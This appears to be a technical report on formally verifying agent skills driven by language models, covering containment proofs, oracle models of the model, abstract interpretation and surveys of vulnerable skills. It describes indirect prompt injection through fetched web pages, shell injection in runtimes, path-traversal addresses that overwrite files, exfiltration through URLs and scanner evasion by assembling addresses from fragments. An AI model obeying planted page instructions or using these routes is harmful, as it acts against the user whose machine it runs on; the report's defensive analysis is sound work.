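# Formal verification of software partly controlled by a language model: abstract interpretation, effect systems and their limits

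## Software that takes instructions from a language model

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a program can and cannot do. Engineers have applied it for decades to software such as compilers and flight systems. In recent years, programs usually called agents have become common. In an agent, a large language model (a system that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue any text it receives) determines part of what the program does next. Ordinary code reads the model's output and acts on it by opening files, contacting websites and starting other programs. Nobody can yet prove much about what the model will output, but the code around it can be analysed with the same methods as any other code.

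### One request, step by step

A language model alone can only return text. The *runtime* is the ordinary program that calls the model, receives its output and carries out any tool calls in it. A *tool call* is structured text that names an operation and gives its arguments, such as "write a file" with a path and the contents.

A *skill* is a package of written instructions, and optionally scripts, that an agent can load and use. Anthropic introduced the Agent Skills format in October 2025. Its *Specification* requires only a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which contains a short header (a name and a description) followed by instructions in plain prose.

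One example is a skill that fetches a web page and saves a summary of it. Its SKILL.md file instructs the model to run a Python script, fetch.py, on the page's address, summarise the text the script prints, and save the summary in a folder called notes. The skill closely follows a worked example in Metere's *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), with the notes folder added. A user starts the skill and asks for a summary of example.com/news.

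| Step | What happens | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The runtime joins its standing instructions, the text of SKILL.md and the user's request into one text, the prompt | ordinary code |
| 2 | The model outputs a tool call: run fetch.py on example.com/news | sampled |
| 3 | The runtime parses the tool call and starts the script | ordinary code |
| 4 | The script downloads the page, writes a copy into a folder called .cache, reads the copy back and prints its text | ordinary code |
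| 5 | The runtime appends the printed text to the prompt | ordinary code |
| 6 | The model outputs a second tool call: write this summary to notes/news.md | sampled |
| 7 | The runtime writes the file and appends a confirmation to the prompt | ordinary code |
| 8 | The model outputs a closing message to the user | sampled |

"Sampled" means that the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text, and a random draw picks one. The same prompt can therefore lead to a different address in step 2, a different operation, or no tool call at all. Switching off the randomness would not help much, because the output would still depend on the prompt and on billions of numerical weights, which lack the readable structure of a program. Metere likewise says that an analyser can recover a script's possible actions from its source, but that no such analyser yields anything useful about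 the model.

Outsiders can influence the model at step 5, where the text of the web page joins the same prompt as the user's request. The model cannot reliably tell the two apart, so whoever wrote the page can include instructions for the model, an attack called indirect prompt injection. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes why this matters for skills in particular. A typical SKILL.md gives a command with blanks in it, the model fills the blanks from the user's request or from outside content, and the runtime executes the finished command with all the user's privileges. An attacker who writes a hostile page cannot change the code but may well influence its inputs.

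### Permissions and the record of a run

An *effect* is anything a program does beyond computing a value. Step 4 has three effects (contacting a website, writing a file and reading a file) and step 7 has one. A *capability* is a named kind of permitted action, usually with a limit on its target, such as "contact hosts under example.com". Some programming languages use the word more narrowly, to mean an unforgeable value that lets any code holding it perform the action.

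The *manifest* is the file in which a skill declares the capabilities it needs, and D is the customary letter for the declared set. Suppose that the manifest of the summarising skill reads:

D = { contact hosts under example.com; read files in .cache; write files in notes }

Permission to run the skill's own script comes with installing the skill. The *trace* of a run is the time-ordered list of its tool calls and effects. For the request above it has six entries:

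1. tool call: run fetch.py
2. effect: contact example.com
3. effect: write to .cache
4. effect: read from .cache
5. tool call: write notes/news.md
6. effect: write to notes

The third entry is not in D. The skill's author declared that the script reads the cache but forgot that something has to fill it first. The omission does no harm here. Metere's example has the same omission, which an analysis of the script reveals before anyone runs the skill. Still, the run lacks *containment*, the property that most proofs in this field aim to establish. Containment means that every effect executed in a run belongs to D.

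A manifest of this kind is still mostly a proposal. The Agent Skills format has no field for a full list of capabilities. The closest is an experimental field called allowed-tools, where an author can list tools that the runtime may treat as approved in advance. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Maliciousness* that this is the reverse of a safeguard, since in at least one major agent a listed tool loses its confirmation prompt while every unlisted tool stays available. They examined listings from two marketplaces in the summer of 2026. Of the 6,061 whose headers they could parse, 770 declared any tools, and 457 of those 770 (59%) declared less than the files in the package could do. The 457 figure comes from a scanner built by their own company, which uses a language model to read the files and which no third party has evaluated. The 770 figure is a simple count, and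 it is a serious problem by itself because about seven in eight skills have no declaration to compare with their files.

### What a proof adds to a test

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the outcome with the expected one. Suppose fetch.py contains a branch that sends any page larger than ten megabytes to a compression service on another host. A hundred tests on ordinary news pages will never enter that branch, so they will show contact only with example.com. A formal proof starts from the program's text and the rules of the programming language, and shows that the script's effects stay within a specified set for every address and page size. The proof has to account for the upload because it is in the program's text.

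Pandey and colleagues scanned the packages of 6,309 skill listings and found evidence in half of them that the skill could reach a shell, the command interpreter that can start almost any other program. When they ran nearly all the listings in an isolated environment, typically once each, they saw a shell in use in about one in twelve. Part of the gap may be scanner error, since the scanner's evidence does not prove that a skill can reach a shell. Much of it arises because a single run takes few of the paths through a program.

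An analysis is *sound* if it never misses a behaviour that the program can have. It may still report behaviour that the program cannot have, which is called a *false alarm*. Suppose that fetch.py rejects pages over five megabytes a few lines before the branch with the upload. The upload can then never happen, but an analyser that does not track page sizes will still report it. Better engineering can remove some false alarms but not all of them. Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem in 1953 showing that no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it will ever show a given behaviour. An analyser that always returns an answer must therefore sometimes be wrong, and if it is sound, all its errors are false alarms.

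An analyser that returned "any effect is possible" for every script would be sound but useless. It is harder to build one that is sound and also precise enough for a normal script to get a clean result. A clean result rests on assumptions, chiefly that the analyser has no relevant bugs and that it models the programming language correctly. It also covers only the property being checked, so a proof of containment for the summarising skill would not show that the summary is good.

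Most tools that scan skills today do not claim to be sound. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) quotes the documentation of Cisco's scanner, which says that "no findings does not mean no risk". *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillScan, which combines pattern matching with a language model's judgement, and reports how often it fails. Two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and judged 63 to be vulnerable. SkillScan found 52 of these, missed 11 and raised 8 false alarms. Some of the misses came from scripts that assemble a web address from fragments, so the text contains no suspicious address for a pattern to match. A skill's author could do this deliberately to avoid detection. That is the best practical argument for wanting a guarantee even when a scanner already catches most vulnerable skills.

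### What surveys of published skills have found

The most frequently quoted figure on this subject is that 26.1% of published skills have at least one vulnerability. It comes from Liu and colleagues, who collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed the 31,132 that remained after they removed duplicates, near-empty skills, dead links and skills not in English. SkillScan flagged 8,126 of the skills analysed. Allowing for the tool's errors, Liu's team put the true share between 23% and 30%. Bhardwaj, among others, wrongly applies the 26.1% to all 42,447 skills.

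"Vulnerability" overstates much of this. About half of the flagged skills (12.8% of the total) showed only poor hygiene, such as depending on outside software without fixing its version. Another 8.1% showed patterns that could be careless or hostile, and 5.2% showed patterns that the researchers consider strong signs of malice. Even that last label is uncertain, because when they manually reviewed the 87 highest-risk skills, only 23 had clear marks of malicious intent. They also tested 25 skills that the tool flagged with high confidence, and 72% behaved in an exploitable way.

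Li and colleagues used a narrower definition and got a far smaller number. They searched all 48,682 skills that were on the ClawHub registry in March 2026 for scripts that run a value supplied by the agent as a command or as code. Their automatic screen flagged 848 skills. They read every one and confirmed 315, or about 0.6% of the registry. Of the rest, 388 were errors in the automatic analysis. The confirmed flaws are serious. The team rebuilt 22 flaws from skills' own code in a sandbox, and 21 could be exploited from start to finish.

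The same study suggests that the runtime needs a proof as well as the skills. It ran 200 of the flagged skills under a live agent (with gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024) and planted hostile text in the content that the agent processed. The attacker's command ran in 48.5% of the skills, but in only 5.0% did it run through the flaw in the skill. In almost all the other successful attacks it ran in step 3 of the table, because the runtime passed the model's tool call through a shell, which executed a command hidden in the argument before the script started. The summarising skill would be exposed in the same way if its runtime passed the page address to a shell, however carefully fetch.py was written. Later models may follow the planted text less often, but the runtime would still have the defect, which is in ordinary code and of a kind that verification can rule out.

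Estimates of how many skills are deliberately malicious depend heavily on the date and the registry examined. Bhardwaj reports that early in 2026 the firm Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed on the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and that 335 of them belonged to a single campaign that installed password-stealing software. *MalSkills* (2026) presents a detector that flagged 620 skills across seven registries, of which two of its authors confirmed 400 as malicious. Many of the others were benign skills that did risky-looking things. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the SKILL.md files of 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75%, but the highest scores went mostly to legitimate security tools.

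The alarms in these last cases are correct in the formal sense. A tool for testing network security does read credentials and open connections, and a sound analysis ought to report that it can. An analysis of effects cannot judge whether the tool should do so, because that depends on its purpose. The analysis can, however, compare a skill's possible effects with a declared set, and that comparison applies to harmless skills as well as hostile ones. Harmless skills are by far the larger group. In the survey by Pandey and colleagues, seven listings in ten had access to at least one sensitive kind of action, and about one in twenty looked malicious.

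It therefore matters to the computer's owner whether an honest skill can do anything outside D when the model using it has just read a hostile web page. For fetch.py and the runtime, this is a question about program text, the kind of question a proof can answer. But the tool calls that start both of them come from the model, which cannot be predicted, so the problem is to determine what can still be proved about the program as a whole.

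## How the language model is represented in a proof

A proof about a whole agent needs a stand-in for the model, and this stand-in is usually called an *oracle*. The term goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1939 described a machine that follows fixed rules but can query an outside source and accept whatever it answers. One can reason about such a machine without knowing how the source produces its answers.

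An agent has the same structure. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes it with two functions. The first takes the current state of the runtime and returns the next prompt. The second takes the state and the model's response, and either returns a new state or ends the run. Both functions are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same result. If the state includes the files and web pages that the agent can reach, all the unpredictability comes from the response. What one can prove therefore depends on what one assumes about the response, and researchers have made three different assumptions.

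### An adversary behind a fixed interface

Metere splits a skill into a script side and a model side. The script side, S, is a finite list of programs, each with a name, a language and a source text. For each program p, the rules of its language determine the set E(p) of all effects that p can have on any input. Each effect is a pair of a capability and a target. For the simple version of fetch.py, E(p) contains three pairs: contacting hosts under example.com, writing in .cache and reading in .cache.

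The model side, A, reads the prompt and emits a tool call, a plain message to the user or a signal that its turn is over. Metere specifies nothing else about A. Each entry in a run's trace has a label for the side it came from. In the six-entry trace of the summarising skill, the two tool calls come from the model side and the three effects of fetch.py from the script side.

Metere separates the scripts from the language model, A, because only the scripts can be analysed from their source. His one structural assumption is that the runtime can intercept every tool call before it reaches the operating system or the network. This lets him treat A as an adversary that emits whatever tool calls do the most damage, in any order.

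This representation suits theorems of the form "whatever the model emits, every executed effect belongs to D", which concern one run at a time. Metere's formal definition of containment is stricter because it also counts tool calls that the runtime refused. No proof could establish that version for an unrestricted model, which can always emit a tool call whose effect is outside D. His argument supports the version that counts only executed effects.

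### A function from prompts to programs

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) studies agents in which the model writes short programs instead of single tool calls. The runtime checks the types of each program (roughly, which kinds of values and effects it involves) before running it. The paper represents the model as a function that returns a program. Its inputs are a prompt, a list of definitions the program may use, and a limit on how many levels deep the program may call further models. Any computable function is allowed, including one that returns hostile code every time. If a program fails the type check, it never runs and the call produces an empty result.

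The proof relies on the model's function being computable, which lets Zhou and his co-authors replace every call to the model with ordinary code that computes the same function. The resulting program has the same traces but contains no model, so whatever the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for the agent. A generated program may itself call a model, which may generate another program that calls a model, and so on. The limit on depth ensures that the replacement ends.

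Representing the model as a function assumes that it always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which isn't true of a sampled model. This simplification matters for properties that compare runs. Noninterference, for example, requires that two runs with different secrets look the same to an outside observer. If the model samples its answers, the two runs could differ by chance, and a plain comparison would wrongly count the difference as a leak. Zhou and colleagues consider randomness irrelevant to the properties they study, and suggest storing and reusing the model's answers where determinism is necessary. They are clearly right about containment, which can be checked on each trace separately. For comparisons between runs, their remedy helps only if the system actually stores and reuses the answers.

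### A probability distribution over responses

The third approach includes the model's randomness. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, define LLMbda, a very small programming language for proving things about agents. One operation adds a prompt to the conversation, and another receives the model's response. LLMbda represents the model as a table that gives the probability of each possible response to each conversation.

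The weight of a run is the product of the probabilities of the responses in it. The probability of a final state is the sum of the weights of all runs that end in it. These probabilities can sum to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that a run never reaches a final state.

This representation allows theorems about probabilities. The main theorem for LLMbda is a form of noninterference, meaning that changing a secret does not change the probability that an observer receives any particular result, leaving aside whether a run finishes.

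The noninterference theorem holds for any probabilities in the table, so nobody needs to know them. It does assume that a response depends only on the conversation. If a provider kept notes from a user's earlier sessions and added them to the model's input without the runtime tracking them, a secret from one session could surface in another by a route that the proof leaves out. The function that Zhou and his co-authors use has the same weakness, since its inputs are also fixed. Metere's adversary does not, because a proof that covers every output holds regardless of what information the model has.

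### Linking the probabilities to a program that runs

A theorem about distributions does not directly describe an actual agent, because the interpreter that executes an LLMbda program sends one prompt, gets one response and continues. Garby and colleagues connect such theorems to the interpreter with a result they call *oracular correctness*. They wrote both the interpreter and the proofs in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so the result applies to the code that runs the agent.

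The proof treats the oracle as an infinite table of responses, filled in before the run. The interpreter looks up each response by the number of the current request (0 for the first in the run, 1 for the next, and so on) and the conversation so far. With a given table, the interpreter is an ordinary deterministic program. The randomness comes from filling in the table, where each entry is drawn independently from the model's distribution for that conversation. The theorem states that the probability of any final state under the semantics equals the probability that the interpreter reaches that state with a randomly filled table.

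Their worked example is a program that asks the model to flip a coin twice and counts the heads. The model follows the instruction exactly, and the coin lands heads with probability 0.3. A run reads just two entries of the book, so all books fall into four groups (apart from a set with probability zero):

| Reply to request 0 | Reply to request 1 | Probability of such a book | Heads counted |
|---|---|---|---|
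| heads | heads | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 2 |
| heads | tails | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 1 |
| tails | heads | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 1 |
| tails | tails | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0 |

The probability of exactly one head is therefore 0.42. The semantics gives the same numbers by multiplying the probabilities along each run and then adding the products for runs with the same result. By the theorem, this agreement holds for every LLMbda program, including those that run code written by the model.

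The result depends on numbering the requests, because a program can go back to an earlier conversation and ask the same question again. If the book had only one entry per conversation, the second answer would always repeat the first, whereas a real model would sample a new answer.

In live use, a call to a real model over the network replaces each look-up in the book. The probabilities stay the same, because a run reads each entry at most once and the entries are independent. This requires the model to always return something, so that the probabilities for each conversation sum to one. When a network request fails, the interpreter treats the error message as the response. The draws must also be independent, which they would not be if the provider answered repeated prompts with stored responses. The proof doesn't cover the code that makes the network call. It also doesn't cover the outside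 world, because LLMbda treats all data sources as part of the program, a simplification that the paper lists as a limitation.

### Every output, and probability 1

Suppose a worst-case theorem establishes that no answer book leads the agent to an effect outside D. The set of books that break containment is then empty, so it has probability zero under every distribution. Containment therefore holds with probability 1 for every model.

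Changes to the model or the conversation do not invalidate the proof, because it covers every entry the interpreter could read. Retraining the model or raising its temperature (a setting that makes unlikely text more likely) changes the probabilities of the responses. A prompt injection changes the conversation, so the interpreter reads different entries. The proof also holds if the responses depend on one another or if an attacker picks them.

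The worst-case claim does not follow from the probabilistic one. A particular model may stay within D with probability 1 only because it gives probability zero to the outputs that would break containment. Many runtimes let the model choose only among, say, the 50 most likely fragments of text at each step, which makes all other fragments impossible. If someone raises the limit to 100, outputs that had probability zero can occur. The probabilistic claim would be as strong as the worst-case one only if it held for all possible models, because those include one that always emits the harmful output.

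A small example shows how a proof can cover every output without listing them. Suppose that the author of the summarising skill has added the missing permission to write in .cache, and that the runtime offers three tools: run fetch.py, read a file in .cache, and write a file in notes. If the model may make at most five tool calls, the number of possible sequences of tools is

1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 364,

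where the 1 is the run with no tool calls. Suppose also that each tool has only effects in D, whatever its arguments and whatever happened before. A run with no calls has no effects outside D, and adding one more call to a run that is within D keeps it there. This argument, an induction, covers all 364 sequences with only three facts to check, and it would work equally well without the limit of five.

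One can also list the sequences here, but their number grows very quickly. Metere gives about 210 million for ten declared capabilities and eight calls, even when he counts all undeclared capabilities as one.

Now suppose that there is no such proof, and that tests have shown the model making a harmful call in 0.1% of steps. If the steps are independent, the probability of at least one harmful call in 1,000 is

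1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63.

To get the probability over 1,000 calls below 1%, the rate per call would have to fall to about 0.001%. Independence between calls is also doubtful, since a hostile web page stays in the prompt and can influence every later step. Without independence, we can conclude from a rate of 0.1% per call only that the probability over 1,000 calls is between 0.1% and 100%.

An experiment by Zhou and colleagues shows how misleading a good test result can be. They used part of AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads, with 105 combinations of a user's task and an attack. Four recent models resisted all 105, even with the security policies switched off. The researchers then changed the agent so that whenever a model read planted text, it received that text as its entire prompt. Without the policies, between 16% and 42% of the attacks now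 succeeded, depending on the model. With the policies on, none succeeded in 2,940 runs. (The benchmark's scorer flagged 29 of these, but a manual review found no violations.)

The researchers gave the attacker control of the prompt, so these percentages do not estimate how often real attacks succeed. The test was still milder than the worst case in a proof, because the models could decline the planted request, and most attacks failed even without the policies.

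### What the proof gives up

The proof is general because it assumes nothing about how the model behaves. The theorem has to hold even for a model that ends its turn immediately or fills every note with nonsense. It therefore cannot show that the summarising skill will ever produce a summary, or that the model will refuse a harmful request that D permits, even if the model has refused every such request in testing.

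Assuming nothing about the model also makes the system less useful. The runtime has to place the same restrictions on a model that has followed a planted instruction and one that has ignored it. In the experiment with forced injections, the models completed 67% to 76% of the users' tasks with the policies off and 40% to 48% with them on. Part of that loss depends on the particular policies, and better ones might reduce it. But some useful actions are dangerous only when the model has been misled, and a rule that covers every output has to block them even when the model has not been.

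Assuming something about the model's probabilities could recover some of what is lost, but Metere decides against it. It would require an accurate probabilistic description of the deployed model, which companies that keep their weights private do not provide, and he thinks containment is already the strongest property his setting needs. He would welcome such results for models with public weights, but as an addition to the worst-case proof. Even public weights would not be enough, because they allow one to calculate the probability of a given response to a given prompt, but an attacker can choose from an enormous number of prompts.

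If a proof assumes nothing about the model, its conclusion must follow entirely from facts about the code. The example with 364 sequences relied on the assumption that each tool has only effects in D, whatever its arguments. For fetch.py, someone still has to prove this from the source.

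## Bounding a script's effects by abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation automatically derives such facts from a program's text. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977, and the aircraft, car and space industries now routinely use tools built on it. An abstract interpreter works through a program using summaries that each represent a set of inputs.

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that is automatic, accepts every program and always answers correctly. Miné (2017), in *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation*, sorts formal methods by which of these properties they lack. Proof assistants are not fully automatic, because a person has to guide the proof. Model checkers are not fully general, because they handle only restricted models of a program or runs up to a fixed length. Abstract interpretation is automatic and covers every run of the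 original source, but it raises false alarms. This trade-off seems right for skills, because nobody is going to write proofs by hand for tens of thousands of small scripts, but an author can be asked to look into an alarm.

### Running a program on summaries

The simplest useful summary of a number is an interval. Take the earlier version of fetch.py that rejects pages over five megabytes before it reaches the branch that uploads pages over ten. The analyser has no information about the page at the start, so it records the size in megabytes as [0, ∞). Only pages of up to five megabytes get past the rejection, so after that line it records [0, 5]. The upload requires a size above 10, and no number in [0, 5] meets that condition, so the analyser rules out the upload on every run and raises no alarm.

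The theory uses a *concrete domain* of sets of actual values and an *abstract domain* of summaries. For a whole program, each value is a program state, meaning the contents of all variables at one moment. The *concretisation* map, γ, takes a summary to the set it stands for, so γ([0, 5]) is the set of all sizes from 0 to 5. The *abstraction* map, α, takes a set to the most precise summary that covers it, so α({1, 2, 4}) = [1, 4]. That interval also covers 3, which was not in the set. A summary can be imprecise in this way, but it always covers every actual value.

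Summaries have an order, in which a ⊑ b means that b covers everything a covers, as in [1, 4] ⊑ [0, 5]. The *join* of two summaries, a ⊔ b, is the least summary that covers both, so [0, 1] ⊔ [4, 5] = [0, 5]. The analyser takes a join wherever two branches of a program meet, because either branch may have run. The order has a greatest summary, *top* (⊤), which covers everything, and a least summary, *bottom* (⊥), which covers nothing and which the analyser assigns to code that no run can reach, such as the upload above.

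The two maps should fit together so that, for every set S and every summary a,

α(S) ⊑ a if and only if S ⊆ γ(a).

Mathematicians call such a pair of maps a Galois connection. It lets an analysis compare summaries instead of the sets they describe, which may be infinite. In some abstract domains, some sets have no best summary, so there is no α. An analysis can work without α, but it still needs γ to define what each summary means.

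For each kind of instruction the analyser has a *transfer function*, a rule that computes the summary after the instruction from the summary before it. For "add 1 to x", the rule adds 1 to both ends of the interval for x. Let f be what the instruction does to a set of states, and f♯ its transfer function. Then f♯ is sound if, for every summary a,

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f♯(a)).

In words, if the instruction runs on any state that the old summary covers, the new summary covers the outcome.

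The whole analysis is sound by induction over the steps of a run. The first summary covers the initial state. If the summary before an instruction covers the current state, the formula guarantees that the summary after it covers the next state. The summaries therefore cover every state of every run, of any length. The analyser's developers have to prove the formula once for each kind of instruction, and the result then holds for any program made of those instructions.

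### Loops and widening

A loop may run any number of times, so the analyser cannot follow each possibility separately. It needs one summary for the start of the loop that remains true on every pass. This summary x must cover the state in which the program first reaches the loop and satisfy f♯(x) ⊑ x, where f♯ is now the transfer function for one complete pass, so that another pass adds nothing new. To find x, the analyser repeatedly analyses the loop body and joins each result to the previous summary until the summary stops changing. This stable summary is a *fixpoint*.

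Miné gives an example in which plain repetition fails. Variables A and B start at 0, and a loop adds 1 to both as long as A is below 100.

| Arrival at the start of the loop | Summary of A | Summary of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 3 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| … | … | … |
| 101 | [0, 100] | [0, 100] |
| 102 | [0, 100] | [0, 101] |
| 103 | [0, 100] | [0, 102] |

The interval for A settles after 101 rounds because the loop's test limits A. The interval for B never settles, although in a real run B always equals A and stops at 100. Intervals describe each variable separately, so the analyser does not record that the two are equal and cannot use the limit on A to bound B.

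*Widening* forces the repetition to end. The usual version for intervals replaces any bound that moved between one round and the next with infinity. Here it turns both summaries into [0, ∞) as soon as they start to grow, and another round changes nothing. One further pass without widening then recovers the limit on A from the loop's test, but B stays at [0, ∞), which is true but imprecise. An abstract domain that records linear inequalities between variables could record that A equals B and find the limit of 100, but its algorithms are slower.

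### Summaries of effects

To bound effects, the analyser keeps a second record next to the values of the variables, namely the effects that the script may have had so far. In the scheme that Metere calls Method A, this record is a set of pairs. Each pair has a capability and an abstract argument, which is a pattern for a host name or a file path, an interval for a number, or ⊤ for anything else. An example is

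{ (contact host, *.example.com), (read file, files in .cache) }.

The empty set is bottom, the set of all effects is top, and the join is the union. This is the *effect lattice*.

Most transfer functions that add effects are for library calls, and the analyser takes them from a table written for each programming language. In Python, requests.get(u) downloads from the address u, so it adds the pair (contact host, the hosts possible in the summary of u). Opening a path p for writing adds (write file, the summary of p). Ordinary text handling adds no effects, but it changes the summaries that later calls use. If a script does something the analyser cannot summarise, such as executing text as code, the analyser must record ⊤.

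Metere's definition needs two corrections. He orders the summaries by set inclusion. Taken literally, this would reject a script that contacts only news.example.com when the manifest allows *.example.com, because the two pairs differ and so neither set contains the other. The order has to compare the effects that the pairs cover. He also calls the lattice finite, but its finite list of capabilities can be combined with infinitely many patterns and intervals.

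This matters as soon as a script has a loop. Suppose a script saves a long article page by page, as .cache/1.html, .cache/2.html and so on. Each round adds a path to the effect summary, so the summaries form an infinite ascending chain, like those for B above. The repetition would always end by itself in a finite lattice, but in this one the analyser needs widening, which Metere does prescribe for loops. A well-designed widening replaces the number, the only part of the path that changes, with "one or more digits", and the resulting pattern stays inside .cache. A cruder one might replace everything after ".cache/" with "any text", which would still be sound but would set off a false alarm, for a reason shown in the next example.

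### A short script, line by line

Here is a version of fetch.py without any checks, with the import lines omitted. It runs in the skill's own folder. It names the cached copy after the part of the address that follows the third slash, so the page at https://example.com/news is saved to .cache/news. allow_redirects=False prevents the server from redirecting the script to another host.

```
1  url  = sys.argv[1]
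2  rest = url.split("/", 3)[3]
3  page = requests.get(url, allow_redirects=False).text
4  path = ".cache/" + rest
5  open(path, "w").write(page)
6  print(open(path).read())
```

The address on line 1 comes from the model. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so the analyser starts with "any string" for the address. It does the same for the downloaded page, since the website's owner controls what the page contains.

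| Line | Summary of the new value | Effect added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | url: any string | none |
| 2 | rest: any string | none |
| 3 | page: any string | contact any host |
| 4 | path: ".cache/" followed by any string | none |
| 5 | | write any such path |
| 6 | | read any such path |

Printing only returns text to the runtime, so it does not count as an effect here. The manifest from the start of the report allows the skill to contact hosts under example.com, read files in .cache and write files in notes. All three effects in the table fail the check against this manifest.

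The network alarm is correct, because a model that has read a planted instruction can pass https://attacker.net/x as the address, and the script will connect to it. Improving the analyser therefore could not remove the alarm.

The file alarms are genuine even though every path begins with ".cache/", because ".." in a path means the folder above. If the model passes https://attacker.net/../SKILL.md, the script writes to .cache/../SKILL.md, which is the skill's own instruction file, and replaces its contents with a page the attacker chose. With enough repetitions of "..", the script can overwrite any file that the user can. The summary "'.cache/' followed by any string" therefore covers files all over the disk, and an analyser that treated the prefix as a limit would be unsound. The analyser must work out where the ".." leads or establish that the rest of the path cannot contain one.

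The following version has a test on the host name and a safer way of naming the copy.

```
1   url  = sys.argv[1]
2   host = urlparse(url).hostname
3   rest = url.split("/", 3)[3]
4   if host != "example.com":
5       sys.exit("host not allowed")
6   page = requests.get("https://" + host + "/" + rest,
                        allow_redirects=False).text
7   name = hashlib.sha256(url.encode()).hexdigest()
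8   path = ".cache/" + name
9   open(path, "w").write(page)
10  print(open(path).read())
```

| Line | Summary of the new value | Effect added |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | url, host, rest: any string | none |
| 4–5 | host: "example.com" | none |
| 6 | page: any string | contact example.com |
| 7 | name: 64 hexadecimal digits | none |
| 8 | path: ".cache/" followed by 64 hexadecimal digits | none |
| 9 | | write such a path |
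| 10 | | read such a path |

The analyser considers both outcomes of the test on line 4. If the host is not "example.com", the script exits, so the analyser assigns ⊥ to whatever would follow. Otherwise the host is "example.com". The analyser then joins the two branches, and since ⊥ represents no possible states, the result is "example.com". Every run that reaches line 6 has passed the test, so the analyser can again bound the script's network access.

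The script also has to use the value that it tested. If line 6 still downloaded from url, the analyser would again report "any host", because it keeps separate summaries for host and url, and a test on host does not narrow the summary for url. A richer domain could record that host came from url, but the analyser would still need to know that urlparse and the download library always agree on which part of an address is the host, and for malformed addresses they may not. Building a new address from the tested host avoids this problem. The new address needs a slash after the host, because "https://example.com" followed by any string includes https://example.com.attacker.net.

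For the file name, the script uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into 64 hexadecimal digits. These include neither slashes nor dots, so the path stays inside .cache whatever the address was. (This assumes that nobody has placed a symbolic link there, an entry that redirects to a file elsewhere.)

Two of the three effects now lie within D. The write to .cache still fails, but now because the manifest doesn't list it.

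### What a passed check guarantees

Metere's own example arrives at the same point. He writes Ê(p) for the analyser's estimate of E(p), the exact set of a script's effects. For his script the analysis reports

Ê(p) = { (contact host, *.example.com), (read file, ./.cache/), (write file reversibly, ./.cache/) }.

Only the write is outside D, and the operator can declare it or change the script. Metere says the method's most common practical benefit is catching this kind of drift, in which a script changes but its manifest is not updated. That is plausible, but he gives only this one example and no count of such cases.

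Metere gives the result without the script. The script must fix or test the host name somewhere, or the analysis would have returned "any host", but readers can't see where. They also can't check the reversible write listed in the result. Metere treats reversible and irreversible writes as different capabilities, and his rule counts opening a file for writing in Python as irreversible. If the script opens its cache file in the ordinary way, adding the reversible permission to the manifest would leave the irreversible write undeclared.

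Metere's Theorem 1 states what follows from a passed check. Suppose that Ê(p) lies within the declared set D for every script p in the skill. Then every effect that any of the scripts has, in any run and on any input, belongs to D. The argument has two parts:

E(p) ⊆ Ê(p) ⊆ D.

The left inclusion is the soundness of the analysis. Metere sketches a proof, by induction on the structure of the program, that it holds for all scripts if every transfer function is sound. A computer checks the right inclusion for each skill. Elsewhere Metere says that the exact set E(p) is computable for the common scripting languages. Rice's theorem contradicts this, but the mistake does not affect the proof, which uses only the estimate.

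The analysis guarantees that the checked version of fetch.py, with a corrected manifest, contacts no host except example.com and neither reads nor writes files outside .cache. This guarantee excludes the files that Python and its libraries read for their own purposes, and it relies on a correct table of library functions. It covers every address the model might pass, every page the site might return and any number of runs in any order, so a planted instruction can change the arguments but cannot make the script exceed these limits. The proof in the example with 364 sequences of tool calls required that each tool has only effects in D, and the analysis now proves this for fetch.py.

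The check does not cover tool calls that the model makes outside the script, such as the one that writes notes/news.md. It also does not limit what the script may send to a permitted host. The model could put private text after the slash in the address, and example.com would receive it.

A failed check proves much less, because the alarm may be false. Patrick Cousot's overview page, *Abstract Interpretation*, notes that industry has used tools that raise very few or no false alarms on specific families of programs and properties. Published skills are far more varied than flight software, so a general analyser for them is unlikely to do as well. But a skill's author can often rewrite a few lines so that the analyser can follow them. Building the address from the tested host was one such change.

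Whether the guarantee applies to a tool depends on how the tool computes its estimate. The version of Method A in Metere's own framework scans the source with regular expressions, and he presents full analysis engines as optional replacements. Theorem 1 applies to the regular-expression version only if the patterns detect every effect the script can have, and Metere does not show that they do.

### Four levels of access

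SkillFortify, the tool that Bhardwaj presents, uses a much smaller lattice. It has four levels of access,

NONE ⊑ READ ⊑ WRITE ⊑ ADMIN,

where ADMIN includes the power to grant access to others. A summary assigns one level to each of eight resources: the file system, the network, environment variables (settings that a program inherits, often including passwords), the shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. There are 4^8 = 65,536 possible summaries. The join takes the higher level for each resource, and the check against a manifest consists of eight comparisons. Because each resource can rise at most three times, a summary can grow at most 24 times before it stops. Loops therefore need no widening, and the analysis has no patterns to compute with.

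The lattice cannot represent arguments, however. The most precise summary it allows of the unchecked fetch.py is READ for the network, WRITE for the file system and NONE for everything else. The manifest, which allows contact with example.com and writing in notes, translates to the same levels, so the script passes even though it can contact any host and overwrite the user's files. The check also misses the undeclared cache write. Limiting the network to READ does not prevent a script from sending data out, since even a plain download request sends its address to the server, and the address can contain data.

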